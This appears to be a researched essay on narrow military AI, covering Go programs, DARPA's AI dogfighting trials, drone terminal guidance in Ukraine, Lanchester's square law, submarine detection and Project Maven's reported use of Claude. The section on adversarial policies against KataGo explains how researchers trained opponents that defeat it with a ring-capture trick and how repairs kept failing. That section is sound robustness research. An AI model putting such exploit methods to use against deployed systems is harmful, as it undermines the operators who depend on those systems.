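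The amount of hardware still mattered. Pascutto had the method within a week, but Facebook started later and overtook him in a few months. Once Facebook released its network, others needed less computing of their own, and Leela Zero's volunteers used ELF's networks to generate some of their training games. This sharing continues. In March 2026, ten years after AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, KataGo announced on its website a strong new network that an outside contributor had trained mostly on the project's public data, with sponsorship from the company ZhiziGo.

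This resembles Horowitz's scenario in which commercial AI spreads widely and nobody keeps a lead for long. The Go example is weaker evidence about military systems, whose makers seldom publish their methods and cannot always generate their own data. Developers of Go programs also had no strong reason to keep their methods secret. DeepMind gained more in reputation from publishing than it could have from being the only company with a superhuman Go program.

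### Beating a superhuman program with bad play

Professionals and amateurs had used KataGo for about three years when *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) showed a way to beat it almost every time. The researchers trained an opponent, called an adversary, against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own side of each game, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers therefore needed a copy of KataGo they could run on any position, but they did not need to inspect its parameters. The adversary started by playing randomly against an early, weaker version of KataGo and moved on to stronger versions as it began to win.

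The first adversary exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It got KataGo, playing without search, to pass while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. It won 99.9 per cent of its games after training with 0.13 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the same adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

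They trained a second adversary against the corrected program, and its method has proved much harder to block. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, then captures the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often drops only one move before the capture. With 4,096 search steps per move, KataGo plays well above the level of the best humans, but the adversary beat it in 97 per cent of 1,000 games. The adversary still won 72 per cent of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million steps per move, which takes over an hour on good consumer hardware.

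The adversary plays Go poorly and loses to human amateurs, who can see that the ring is in danger. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong player, learned the trick by studying the adversary's games. Playing on a public server without a computer's help, he won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

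Other players have used the trick on Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and Tencent's FineArt. The adversary itself did much worse against programs it had not trained on, winning 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF. Humans seem to have been better at applying the general idea to different programs.

In December 2022 Wu began training KataGo on some games that started from positions containing such rings, at first 0.08 per cent of the total. With this training, KataGo was beating the original adversary in 94.1 per cent of games by May 2023, even without search, according to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. But when the researchers trained the adversary further against each repaired network, it started winning again.

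| KataGo network | Search steps per move | Games won by the latest adversary |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, before any repair | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |

The later results come from *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) and *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated trick that makes KataGo give away two stones for no reason. An opponent using it won 91 per cent of games against the December 2023 network at 512 search steps, though the trick worked less well when KataGo searched more.

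They tried two more ambitious repairs. In the first, KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The final KataGo usually beat all the earlier adversaries, but the last adversary won 42 per cent of games against it even at 65,536 steps. The second repair replaced KataGo's type of network, which processes the board by combining information from small areas, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. An adversary beat that program in 78 per cent of games. The researchers now suspect that self-play itself is the problem. A program that plays only copies of itself may never see the positions that would expose a shared mistake.

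The latest KataGo network with published win rates is from May 2024. KataGo has changed a good deal since then, so those rates may not hold for 2026 networks.

People disagree about how much the attack proves. One commenter on a 2023 forum post titled *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* objected that humans had needed a training program and a lot of computing power to find the weakness. The objection is fair, since the ring attack took about 2,200 GPU-days to develop, about 14 per cent of what KataGo's 2022 network had used and more than four times what the original 2019 version had used. But a person could then learn the attack from game records.

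A state that relies on a narrow system can learn little from its average performance about how it will do against an enemy who has studied it. KataGo had beaten nearly everyone who played it normally, and those results did not reveal its weakness. An enemy with a stolen or purchased copy of a system could look for such weaknesses in private and save them for a war. It might not even need the same system, because programs trained in similar ways shared the same flaw. Wang and colleagues warn that an attacker could develop an attack on an open program and then use it on a closed one. A state that catches up by copying a published design may also inherit its weaknesses.

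Military systems differ from KataGo in ways that could help either side. Rivals will find it harder to run millions of practice engagements against a secret weapon than against a free Go program, and the weapon's owner can update it or let a human operator overrule it. A human would have spotted KataGo's error if given time to look, but militaries often want automation for tasks that leave no time. Tseng and colleagues found that repairing a known weakness took much less computing than finding new ones. In their nine-round experiment, the attacking side used 18 times as much computing as the defending side. That favours an owner who learns of an attack early, but in a war the owner might first learn of it by losing a battle.

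### Was AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment"?

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite, and the shock led the United States to spend heavily on science and space. Many writers say that AlphaGo did the same for China. The order of events limits which version of the program could have done so:

- **March 2016:** AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol 4–1 in Seoul.
- **May 2017:** a stronger AlphaGo beats Ke Jie, the world's top player, 3–0 in Wuzhen, China.
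- **20 July 2017:** China's State Council, the country's cabinet, releases its national AI plan.
- **October 2017:** DeepMind publishes AlphaGo Zero.

AlphaGo Zero therefore played no part in the plan. If a Go program influenced it, that program was one of the earlier versions.

The plan aimed to catch up with the United States in AI research by 2020 and make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It covered almost every field, from speech recognition and court records to Arctic robots and military security. Axios' *Sunday's technology stories* (2017) linked it to the Go matches within days and noted that Beijing had blocked live coverage of Ke Jie's defeat. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor in Chinese technology companies, later opened his book *AI Superpowers* with that match and called it China's Sputnik moment. The political scientist James Johnson (2018), in *China and the US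 are Racing to Develop AI Weapons*, linked the same moment to "civil-military fusion", China's policy of sharing technology between companies and the armed forces.

VentureBeat's *Inside China's race to become an AI superpower* dates China's Sputnik moment to the Lee Sedol match, while the South China Morning Post's *'Made in China 2025'* dates it to Ke Jie's defeat. The difference matters because a plan of this scope would have passed through many ministries. The Lee Sedol match took place sixteen months before the plan came out, early enough to have influenced its drafting. Ke Jie lost less than two months before the plan came out, so his defeat could at most have affected its final stages or its reception.

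Much of the press coverage also goes back to a single *New York Times* report. According to Quartz's *China got a wake up call on AI*, the *Times* spoke to two unnamed professors who had advised the government on AI, and they said the Go defeats played a role in the plan's ambitions. Advisers are well placed to know this, but their claim is weaker than Lee's, and two anonymous people cannot show what the State Council would have done without AlphaGo.

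Chinese military writing is a second kind of evidence. Elsa Kania, an American analyst who studies the People's Liberation Army, reported in 2017 that its strategists saw the Lee Sedol match as a turning point and a sign that AI could handle the kind of analysis and strategy that war requires. Their conclusion went well beyond what a win at Go had shown. The writing is good evidence that the match caught officers' attention, but much weaker evidence of why a civilian cabinet adopted a mostly economic plan. The same strategists were also watching American military AI programmes.

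Planning had also begun before the matches. The State Council's "Internet Plus" policy listed AI as a priority in July 2015, three months before AlphaGo beat its first professional. Several ministries issued a three-year plan for AI in May 2016, only two months after the Seoul match. New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* says the government put the Ministry of Science and Technology in charge of carrying out the 2017 plan because it had led earlier AI-related programmes. Rogier Creemers, Triolo and colleagues translated the whole plan, and in their *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, Creemers heads his analysis "Not a Moonshot, but a Legacy of Central Planning".

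Not everyone in China saw AlphaGo as a national humiliation. MIT Technology Review's *China's Go Masters and Researchers Are Optimistic about the Country's AI Future* describes a Go teacher at the Wuzhen match who had once feared that AI would kill the game but was now thinking about how to use it with his pupils.

AlphaGo probably made AI more urgent for Chinese leaders and gave more influence to officials who already wanted a national programme. It is unlikely to have started the programme, and nobody has shown how much money or time it added.

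The comparison with Sputnik is also imperfect, because AlphaGo threatened no one. The rocket that launched Sputnik came from a missile designed to carry nuclear warheads, so the satellite was direct evidence of a military threat. AlphaGo showed that an American-owned company in London had researchers and computers that China might not be able to match, which gave Chinese leaders a sensible reason to respond.

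DeepMind publicized its work and, a few months later, published its method. A government with a secret military system would avoid alerting its rivals or giving them the method, at least until it used the system.

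## Single-task AI in air combat and drone guidance

The history of Go programs is a poor guide to how long an army could keep a lead in AI, but there is enough public evidence on two military uses of narrow AI to judge. Since 2020, the United States has tested AI pilots against human pilots, first in a simulator and then in real fighters. In Ukraine, both armies use image recognition to guide attack drones when jamming cuts the link to the human operator.

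### The AlphaDogfight Trials

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds experimental research for the US military, ran the AlphaDogfight Trials in 2019 and 2020. It wanted to know whether a program could learn to dogfight, or fight another aircraft at close range. Dogfights are rare because modern missiles can hit aircraft the pilot can't see. But pilots have to master dogfighting before they move on to harder missions, and DARPA hoped that a program that did it well would earn their trust. According to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), eight teams, ranging from major defence contractors to a four-person firm, had less than a year to prepare.

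*AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes the simulator, which the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built. The simulator used JSBSim, free software that calculates how an aircraft responds to its controls, and ran much faster than real time. Fifty times per simulated second, each program received the state of both aircraft and set its own aircraft's controls.

The simulated aircraft didn't fire anything. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, who built Lockheed Martin's entry, explain the scoring. A program damaged its opponent by keeping it inside a narrow cone, two degrees wide, that extended from the nose of its own aircraft. The opponent had to be between 500 and 3,000 feet away, and the damage per second was

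(3,000 − d) / 2,500

where d is the distance in feet. The damage rate was therefore 1 at 500 feet, 0.5 at 1,750 feet and zero at 3,000 feet. An aircraft lost when it ran out of health or flew below 1,000 feet, and a fight that lasted five minutes was a draw. A real gun is harder to use, because its shells take time to arrive and the pilot has to aim ahead of a moving target.

The laboratory trained its own practice opponents through self-play, but with a wider range of opponents than AlphaGo Zero had. Its software kept a pool of earlier versions and usually matched the newest one against the stronger of them. When the newest version won often enough, a copy joined the pool. Lockheed Martin's program trained against itself and 30 other opponents, some of which imitated rival teams' tactics.

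Learning to dogfight also required more human help than learning Go. A program that flies at random almost never points at its opponent for long enough to score, so it gets almost no feedback to learn from. Pope and colleagues therefore worked with fighter pilots to design extra rewards for getting behind the opponent and closing in, and penalties for flying too low. They trained three networks with different fighting styles, and a fourth that chose among them ten times a second.

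Training was cheap by military standards. Pope and colleagues used a rented machine with eight GPUs. Three of the networks took up to a month each to train, and the fourth took up to a week. That is at most a little over two GPU-years, compared with 1.4 for KataGo. At $3 per GPU-hour, it would cost up to about $57,000, excluding salaries and earlier versions of the program.

In the final on 20 August 2020, Heron Systems, a small company from Maryland, beat Lockheed Martin by 16 kills to 4. Its program then won all five fights against an experienced F-16 pilot, call sign Banger, who had graduated from the US Air Force's Weapons Instructor Course. It won most of them with accurate head-on shots, which pilots avoid in training because of the risk of collision. Banger lasted longer in the fifth fight by manoeuvring more aggressively.

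Five fights against one pilot is a small sample, but Lockheed Martin's program also beat a graduate of the same course 5–0, so Heron's result was probably not a fluke. At least two companies had therefore built programs of this standard within a year.

The programs had information that no pilot has in a real fight. The simulator gave them the opponent's exact position, speed, orientation and remaining health. DeMay and colleagues acknowledge that this "perfect state information" is unrealistic. They tried to make the match fair by giving Banger a virtual-reality headset that displayed similar data, including the distance to his opponent and their closing speed. But he had to read the display while he flew, whereas the program received every number directly. In a real aircraft, both would have to rely on radar, cameras or eyesight, and either could lose track of the enemy. Colonel Dan Javorsek,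 who managed the programme at DARPA, said that the AI had consistently beaten a human "in this limited environment".

### From the simulator to real aircraft

The trials were preparation for Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a DARPA programme to put such software into real aircraft. DARPA's *ACE program achieves world first for AI in aerospace* (2024) announced that AI had flown an F-16 in a dogfight against one flown by a human. The AI flew the X-62A, an F-16 that the Air Force had modified so that experimental software could control it. The first of these dogfights took place in September 2023, three years after the simulated match.

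Much of the work in between concerned safety. In the simulator, a program did damage fastest 500 feet from its opponent, and a collision could not hurt anyone. The European's *US Air Force Reveals First AI vs Human Dogfight* reports that the real aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. They started with defensive manoeuvres before nose-to-nose attacks. Test pilots sat in the X-62A and could switch the AI off, but did not need to during the dogfights. The team also had to revise the software between flights, changing more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical code over 21 flights.

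Before the 2020 final, Pope and colleagues moved their program to a different model of GPU, and its outputs changed by about one part in a million, probably because the chips rounded numbers differently. At 50 decisions per second, these differences built up until the aircraft flew a noticeably different path, and some wins became losses. The team fixed the problem by cutting off the extra decimal places during training. A program with this sensitivity might still win just as often on average, but real radar and airspeed sensors have errors far larger than one part in a million, so testers can't assume that a real aircraft will repeat what they saw in the simulator.

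The Air Force did not say who won the X-62A dogfights, so there is no public evidence that AI kept its advantage over pilots outside the simulator. Johns Hopkins APL reports that Frank Kendall, the Secretary of the Air Force, flew in the AI-controlled F-16 in May 2024. His flight is evidence that he considered the aircraft safe, but not that it could win a war.

European companies flew a comparable system about two years after the first X-62A dogfight. In May and June 2025, the Swedish manufacturer Saab and the German company Helsing tested Helsing's Centaur AI in a Gripen E fighter, where it manoeuvred the aircraft and signalled to the pilot when to fire. The tests covered combat beyond visual range, which is closer than dogfighting to how modern fighters would fight.

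The United States has also started building combat aircraft with no cockpit. Two prototypes, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, first flew in August and October 2025. They are meant to accompany crewed fighters, which fits Horowitz's expectation that air forces will accept automation more readily when it supports pilots than when it replaces them. China displayed several uncrewed combat aircraft at a parade in Beijing in September 2025. The display revealed little about their software, but it is strong evidence that the United States is not the only country developing such aircraft.

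Bill Gray, chief test pilot at the US Air Force Test Pilot School, said in an account from Edwards Air Force Base that the lessons from the dogfighting program apply to "every task you could give to an autonomous system". As with AlphaGo Zero, the people and methods can move to a new problem more easily than the trained system can. An air force that knows how to test learning software safely could use that knowledge on aircraft, ships or missiles.

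### How a drone steers itself when the link fails

Most drones in the Ukraine war are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot flies by watching live video from an onboard camera. The video and the pilot's commands usually travel by radio. This link is most likely to fail near the target, where the enemy has jammers and hills or trees block the signal to a low-flying drone. If the link fails, an ordinary drone will probably miss.

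Terminal guidance lets the drone finish the attack alone. The pilot selects a target on the screen while the link still works. Software on the drone then looks for the same object in each new video frame, measures its distance from the centre of the frame, and turns the drone to re-centre the object.

Suppose a drone's camera sees a 90-degree field and produces a picture 640 pixels wide. A tank that appears 40 pixels to the left of centre is about seven degrees to the left of where the drone is pointing. The drone turns left, checks the next frame and corrects its course again. It repeats this many times a second until it hits the tank. The target gets larger in the picture as the drone approaches, so the software has to keep updating what it is looking for. This last part of the flight needs no radio link or satellite navigation, so jamming them has no effect.

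A simple tracker only matches patterns of pixels. Image recognition adds a neural network, trained on pictures of military equipment, that can suggest targets to the pilot and help the drone find a vehicle again after smoke briefly hides it.

American weapons have used target recognition and terminal guidance for decades, as a former US Army aviation officer points out in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler 2026). These capabilities are now cheaper and built into more weapons. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, supplies guidance modules for $300 per drone. A million of them would cost $300 million, less than four F-35 fighters at about $80 million each.

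Steckler writes that every uncrewed system in the war still needs at least one human pilot, and many need a crew. A small drone can't carry a powerful computer or the battery to run it, and the best object-detection models that fit on such devices perform about 30 per cent worse than their laboratory versions. The software may also struggle to tell a working tank from a wrecked one. Both armies make recognition harder with inflatable and plywood decoys, smokescreens and covers that hide heat.

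Both armies in Ukraine also have an alternative to terminal guidance that beats jamming without AI. A growing number of drones there trail a fibre-optic cable that carries video and commands to and from the pilot without radio. The cable limits where a drone can go, but it keeps a person in control until impact.

### Hit rates in Ukraine

The most widely quoted figures come from a March 2025 report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. According to Steckler, the report found that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their target from roughly 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. An army then needs fewer than two drones on average for one to get through, instead of five to ten, so a $300 module pays for itself.

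However, the strikes remain imprecise, so a drone that reaches its target may still hit the wrong part of it or do little damage. The rates also depend on the amount of jamming and the pilots' skill, so they are better evidence that guidance helps a great deal than of the exact size of the benefit.

Russia's best-known figure is the hit rate it claims for the Lancet, a drone that circles over an area and then dives at a target with a warhead. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026) puts the claimed rate at 77.7 per cent by mid-2024. A hit rate requires a count of misses, which Russia knows and has good reason to understate. Independent trackers had documented roughly 2,800 Lancet strikes by then, but that count doesn't show how many other launches failed. Ruzic notes that secrecy makes the failure rate hard to verify.

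Lancets cost between $30,000 and $35,000 and attack equipment such as air-defence launchers that can be worth millions, so they could be good value even with a much lower hit rate. Separate reconnaissance drones often find the target and send its coordinates, so the Lancets' success is not all due to AI.

It is hard to say which side had AI guidance first. Ruzic reports that Ukraine began using Bumblebee drones, which can make the final attack autonomously, by early 2025, and that they had completed more than 1,000 combat flights by that spring. Russian Lancets with smuggled Nvidia Jetson modules, small computers for robots and drones, were already in use. On that evidence Russia was first, but a $30,000 Lancet and a cheap FPV drone are different kinds of weapon, and the first reports may have come after first use. It seems clear that neither side had the technology alone for long enough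 to win the war with it.

Sanctions did not prevent Russia from getting the hardware. Steckler notes that both sides' drones have used Jetson computers, which Russia obtains through grey-market suppliers. Each side also regularly gets to study the other's equipment, because an army that sends thousands of drones across the front line will inevitably lose some that are intact enough to learn from. Russian technical intelligence examined captured Bumblebees and praised their components.

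Ruzic argues that shortages forced Russia to adapt faster than Western militaries, whose programmes typically take five to ten years. ZALA, which makes the Lancet drone, responds to complaints from operators within weeks. His evidence supports the claim that speed matters more strongly than the claim that shortages cause it. Ruzic concedes that scarcity can also stop a country from getting the technology or people it needs. The threat of losing the war may better explain why Russia and Ukraine both adapt quickly, and Ruzic considers Ukraine the fastest of all.

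### When larger numbers beat better aircraft

If both sides have similar software, the outcome may depend on how many machines each can afford. Burdette and six colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, examined this in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026). They divide warfare into four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber attack against cyber defence.

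ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable*, a summary of a study, uses an example from 1945 to show how numbers can offset lethality. Germany's Me 262 jet fighter was about nine times as lethal as the American P-51 Mustang, a propeller aircraft, but three Mustangs for every Me 262 would have been enough to match it.

The calculation comes from Frederick Lanchester, an English engineer who analysed air combat in 1916. The Strategist's *Geek of the week* (2013) describes how he contrasted air combat with massed armies fighting on the ground, where a bigger army fires more shots but also gives the enemy more targets. Lanchester reasoned that each aircraft could pick out an opponent, so a side's losses would depend on how many enemies were shooting at it and how effective they were.

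Suppose 100 advanced aircraft fight 300 simpler ones. In a short period, each advanced aircraft has a 9 per cent chance of shooting down an enemy, and each simpler one has a 1 per cent chance.

- The 300 simple aircraft shoot down about 300 × 0.01 = 3 advanced ones, which is 3 per cent of 100.
- The 100 advanced aircraft shoot down about 100 × 0.09 = 9 simple ones, which is 3 per cent of 300.

The advanced side shoots down three aircraft for every one it loses, but both sides have lost the same proportion, so the simple aircraft still outnumber the advanced ones three to one. The same thing happens in each later period until both sides have almost nothing left, and the advanced side doesn't win.

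In general, if there are A advanced aircraft and B simple ones, their losses follow two equations, with time measured in suitable units:

dA/dt = −B and dB/dt = −9A

The quantity 9A² − B² stays constant throughout the fight, because its rate of change is 18A(−B) − 2B(−9A), which equals zero. The advanced side wins if the quantity is positive, and the simple side wins if it is negative. Here it starts at zero, since 9 × 100² = 300² = 90,000. This is an example of Lanchester's square law, under which a side's strength is proportional to the effectiveness of each aircraft and to the square of the number of aircraft.

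| Advanced aircraft | Simple aircraft | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | About 75 advanced |
| 100 | 300 | None on either side |
| 100 | 400 | About 265 simple |
| 300 | 950 | About 304 simple |

The last row uses the numbers from ScienceBlog's example of a modern air war. Having more aircraft also greatly reduces losses. With 400 simple aircraft instead of 300, the winner keeps about 265.

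In the past, building a large enough force to overcome better aircraft usually cost more than building the better aircraft. Burdette and his colleagues think AI could reverse this. An uncrewed fighter doesn't need a cockpit, life support or a trained pilot, and an air force can store it for years like a missile. They estimate that China's crewed J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as an uncrewed fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie would. Three of these uncrewed fighters would cost about 64 per cent as much as one J-20. If two sides spent the same amount, each J-20 would have to be about 22 times (4.7²) as effective as an uncrewed fighter to make the fight even.

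The square law makes the strong assumptions that all aircraft can fight at once and that each can immediately find a new target after a kill. In a war over the Pacific, cheap aircraft with short ranges might not reach the battle, and an enemy could destroy them at their bases. An advanced fighter might also fire from a distance and leave before most of its opponents could respond. But it can't keep shooting once its few missiles are gone.

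The Allies' victory over the Me 262 is also weak evidence for the equation, because Germany was short of fuel and trained pilots by 1945. RAND's researchers treat nine to one as about the greatest advantage a side could have against a sophisticated opponent, but that is a judgement about future wars, and one historical example cannot settle it. Their argument does not depend on the exact square law, however, because numbers will still matter in a less idealised battle if uncrewed aircraft are cheap enough.

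RAND's conclusions on command are more conservative. Its researchers expect militaries to keep mission command, in which senior officers set objectives and local units decide how to achieve them, rather than switch to one central computer that runs the battle or to swarms that make their own decisions. Headquarters and front-line units each know things that the other doesn't, and faster thinking alone can't remove that difference. The researchers also expect AI to help cyber defenders if it can write software with fewer flaws.

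### Who wins, and how both sides fight

So far, narrow systems appear to have changed how both sides fight more than which side wins. Terminal guidance has made jamming less effective, and armies have responded with decoys, smoke and new tactics. AI pilots may push air forces towards larger numbers of cheaper aircraft. But the software gives neither air force an advantage if both have equally good AI pilots, and several companies could build a capable dogfighting program in a year. In Ukraine, both sides had guided drones before either could exploit a monopoly.

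*Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution* (Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), also from RAND, offers a reasonable argument against this view. It argues that large numbers of cheap drones could help the United States defeat a major power with bigger forces. Ukraine has already used drones to hold off a larger state, and if it would have lost without them, then drones have changed who wins. But most of those drones have depended on human pilots, and Ukraine has also relied on artillery, Western weapons and intelligence. AI guidance may have made an important difference, but nobody can isolate its effect on the course of the war.

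Cheap autonomous weapons could still shift power towards states with large factories. Steckler warns that the United States could not mass-produce autonomous drones without Chinese components, because alternatives don't yet exist at the necessary scale. China might therefore gain more from autonomous weapons than the United States, even if its software were no better. This advantage would come from China's industry, so a rival could not gain it by stealing or copying the software.

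A dogfighting program can train its successor to dogfight, and video from drone strikes can help engineers improve the next version of the guidance software, but neither system gives its owner much help in inventing something new. Neither can design a better chip or work out how to defend against a new weapon, so the owner and its rival both have to keep making those advances by other means.

### Could a narrow system find missile submarines?

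The strongest candidate for an exception is a system that does one thing on which a nuclear power's security depends. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), written for OpenAI, links AI's largest effects on the balance of power to the main functions of a state, including deterrence. Several states base much of their deterrence on submarines that an enemy cannot find, which could still retaliate if another country destroyed their missiles on land.

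Suppose one country developed a program that could combine sonar, satellite and magnetic data to locate every missile submarine at sea. The program might be as narrow as AlphaGo Zero, but its owner could threaten to destroy much of a rival's nuclear force before the rival could respond. Britain would be especially exposed because all its nuclear weapons are on submarines.

An AI system for finding submarines might also be unusually hard to copy. It would need secret recordings of submarines and a network of sensors across large areas of ocean, so stealing the software alone would not be enough. A rival that matched a country's AI pilots would roughly restore the earlier balance, but if two countries could each find the other's submarines, both would have more reason to strike first in a crisis.

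The main reply is that better software doesn't remove the physical limits on detecting submarines. Seawater blocks light and most radio waves within a short distance, and background noise can hide a quiet submarine. Even a superintelligent AI cannot analyse information that its sensors did not collect, a point from RAND's work on hiding and finding. The submarine's owner can also use AI to plan routes and coordinate decoys that create false signals. The RAND researchers add that combining data from many sensors is "NP-hard", meaning no known method can solve every case quickly. This is a weaker argument, because a fast approximate answer may be good enough to aim a weapon.

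An attacker would also need to find every submarine at about the same time. If five were at sea and it had an independent 90 per cent chance of finding each, its chance of finding all five would be 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. A single American Ohio-class submarine can carry 20 missiles, each with several warheads, so missing even one submarine could be catastrophic. The attacker could not rehearse such a strike, and good average performance can hide a weakness that an opponent knows how to exploit, as KataGo's record of wins did.

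The United States once had a large lead in tracking submarines. During the Cold War, its SOSUS network of underwater microphones tracked Soviet submarines over long distances. The Soviet Union learned how vulnerable its submarines were, partly from John Walker, an American who spied for it, and responded with quieter submarines and patrols in defended waters near home. It also had missiles on land throughout, so even very good tracking would not have disarmed it.

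These objections make a sudden, disarming breakthrough unlikely, though they don't rule one out. Gradual improvement is easier to imagine. A country that could follow some of a rival's submarines for part of each patrol could not disarm that rival, but the rival might have to spend heavily on quieter boats, more escorts or mobile land-based missiles. Such tracking could seriously weaken the security of a small nuclear power with only one or two submarines at sea.

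## Project Maven: from image recognition to general-purpose models

Project Maven, a US military programme, began in 2017 with narrow image recognition and later added general-purpose models. It allows a rare comparison of the two kinds of AI within one institution. The comparison is imperfect because Maven still relies on image recognition and now uses it alongside the general-purpose models.

### Finding objects in drone video

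In Iraq and Afghanistan, American drones recorded much more video than analysts had time to watch. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, some drones filmed around the clock and nobody reviewed the footage. On 26 April 2017, Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, created a team to apply machine learning to the problem. He argued in his memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)*, that the department had taken only "tentative steps" with AI and had to move much faster.

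According to a 2017 Department of Defense account, the team started with 38 classes of object that were especially important in the fight against Islamic State. To teach a network to recognise a class, people mark examples of it in images by hand. Training then adjusts the network until its labels match theirs, after which it can label video it has never seen. *Project Maven*, an encyclopedia article, reports that people had labelled 150,000 images by December 2017 and expected to reach one million by the following month. One million images would average about 26,000 per class, though one image can contain several objects.

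The software could find a truck and help count the trucks in a convoy, but an analyst still had to work out what the trucks were doing there and whether they mattered.

In the first trial in a war zone, in late 2017, the software examined video from a small ScanEagle drone in the Middle East. UAS Vision reports that it correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60 per cent of the time after a few days, and about 80 per cent of the time just over a week into the trial, after several software updates. These numbers don't distinguish objects the software missed from objects it labelled wrongly, and the two mistakes have very different consequences if someone uses the label to choose a target.

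Google was an early partner. In March 2018, Fortune (2018) quoted the company as saying the military would use its technology only to recognise images "on unclassified data". Google employees protested against working on military AI, and the company withdrew that year. Palantir, an American firm that builds software for combining and analysing data, became the main industry partner.

### Why Maven was easy to adopt

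Maven's software was in use against Islamic State about eight months after Work's memo, whereas most US defence programmes take years or decades to reach a battlefield. The team had begun with six people. In December 2017, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported that intelligence staff strongly praised the software.

Project Maven succeeded partly because it helped with work that analysts were already struggling to finish. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran it, hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who oversaw the project, said in Trajectory Magazine's *Acquiring Algorithmic Aptitude* (2017) that hiring another 1,000 analysts was not realistic. The software therefore made up for a shortage of analysts instead of replacing them.

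In terms of adoption capacity theory, Maven needed little money and hardly any reorganisation. Analysts kept the same duties and reported to the same officers.

### From labelling video to planning strikes

Palantir built the Maven Smart System, a platform that puts image recognition, radar, intelligence reports and the positions of friendly forces on one map. US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, connected it to 179 sources of data in 2024. A strike planned with the system goes through these steps:

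1. An image-recognition model marks a possible target with a yellow box.
2. A person checks the label and selects the target.
3. Software ranks the available aircraft and weapons by measures such as distance, fuel and time to strike.
4. A person chooses one and orders the strike.
5. Drones or satellites film the result, which appears on the same screen.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this work had required eight or nine systems, with people moving information between them by hand. Much of Maven's benefit therefore comes from ordinary software that connects databases. Cukor recalled that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. If that estimate is right, removing the collection work would give them about 33 times as much time for analysis, even without a better AI model.

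The system grew quickly. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) describes a five-year contract to extend Maven to thousands of users at five major commands. The contract was initially worth up to $480 million, and the Pentagon raised the limit to $1.3 billion in May 2025, according to *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters report published by Newsmax. In March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defense, ordered that Maven become a "program of record", which gives it a permanent place in the budget. A senior official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 in September.

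### When language models arrived

An image-recognition model can find a truck but cannot read an informant's report about its owner. A language model can read the report, summarise it and answer questions about it. Palantir demonstrated a battlefield assistant of this kind in 2023, but the demonstration illustrated planned features. In November 2024 Palantir and the AI company Anthropic announced that they would bring Anthropic's model Claude to classified networks. Claude supplied Maven's language features from then until 2026, although neither company has published the date it first ran there.

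Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven, says language models can help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and suggest courses of action. The models can also look for patterns across thousands of image detections. Vision of Humanity describes a more modest use, in which Claude put intelligence reports into plain language for officers. Palantir's documents also describe a tool that helps staff work through the rules for sharing secrets with allies.

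News organisations have linked Claude to two operations, both in 2026. The official evidence is thinner than much of the coverage suggests.

| Event | Officials have said publicly | Unnamed sources have told reporters |
|---|---|---|
| Capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, January 2026 | Nothing specific about Claude | The military used Claude through a Palantir system |
| War with Iran, from 28 February 2026 | Maven helped strike 13,000 targets in 38 days | Claude assessed intelligence, identified targets and simulated battles |
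| Replacement of Claude in Maven | The change was complete "months" before September; staff now use ChatGPT and Grok | The military was still using Claude in late September |

*Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) takes its list of Claude's tasks in Iran from a *Wall Street Journal* report. In early March, Reuters reported that it could not establish whether the military had used Maven in either operation (*Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software*, CNA). Stanley has since confirmed Maven's use against Iran, but not what Claude did there.

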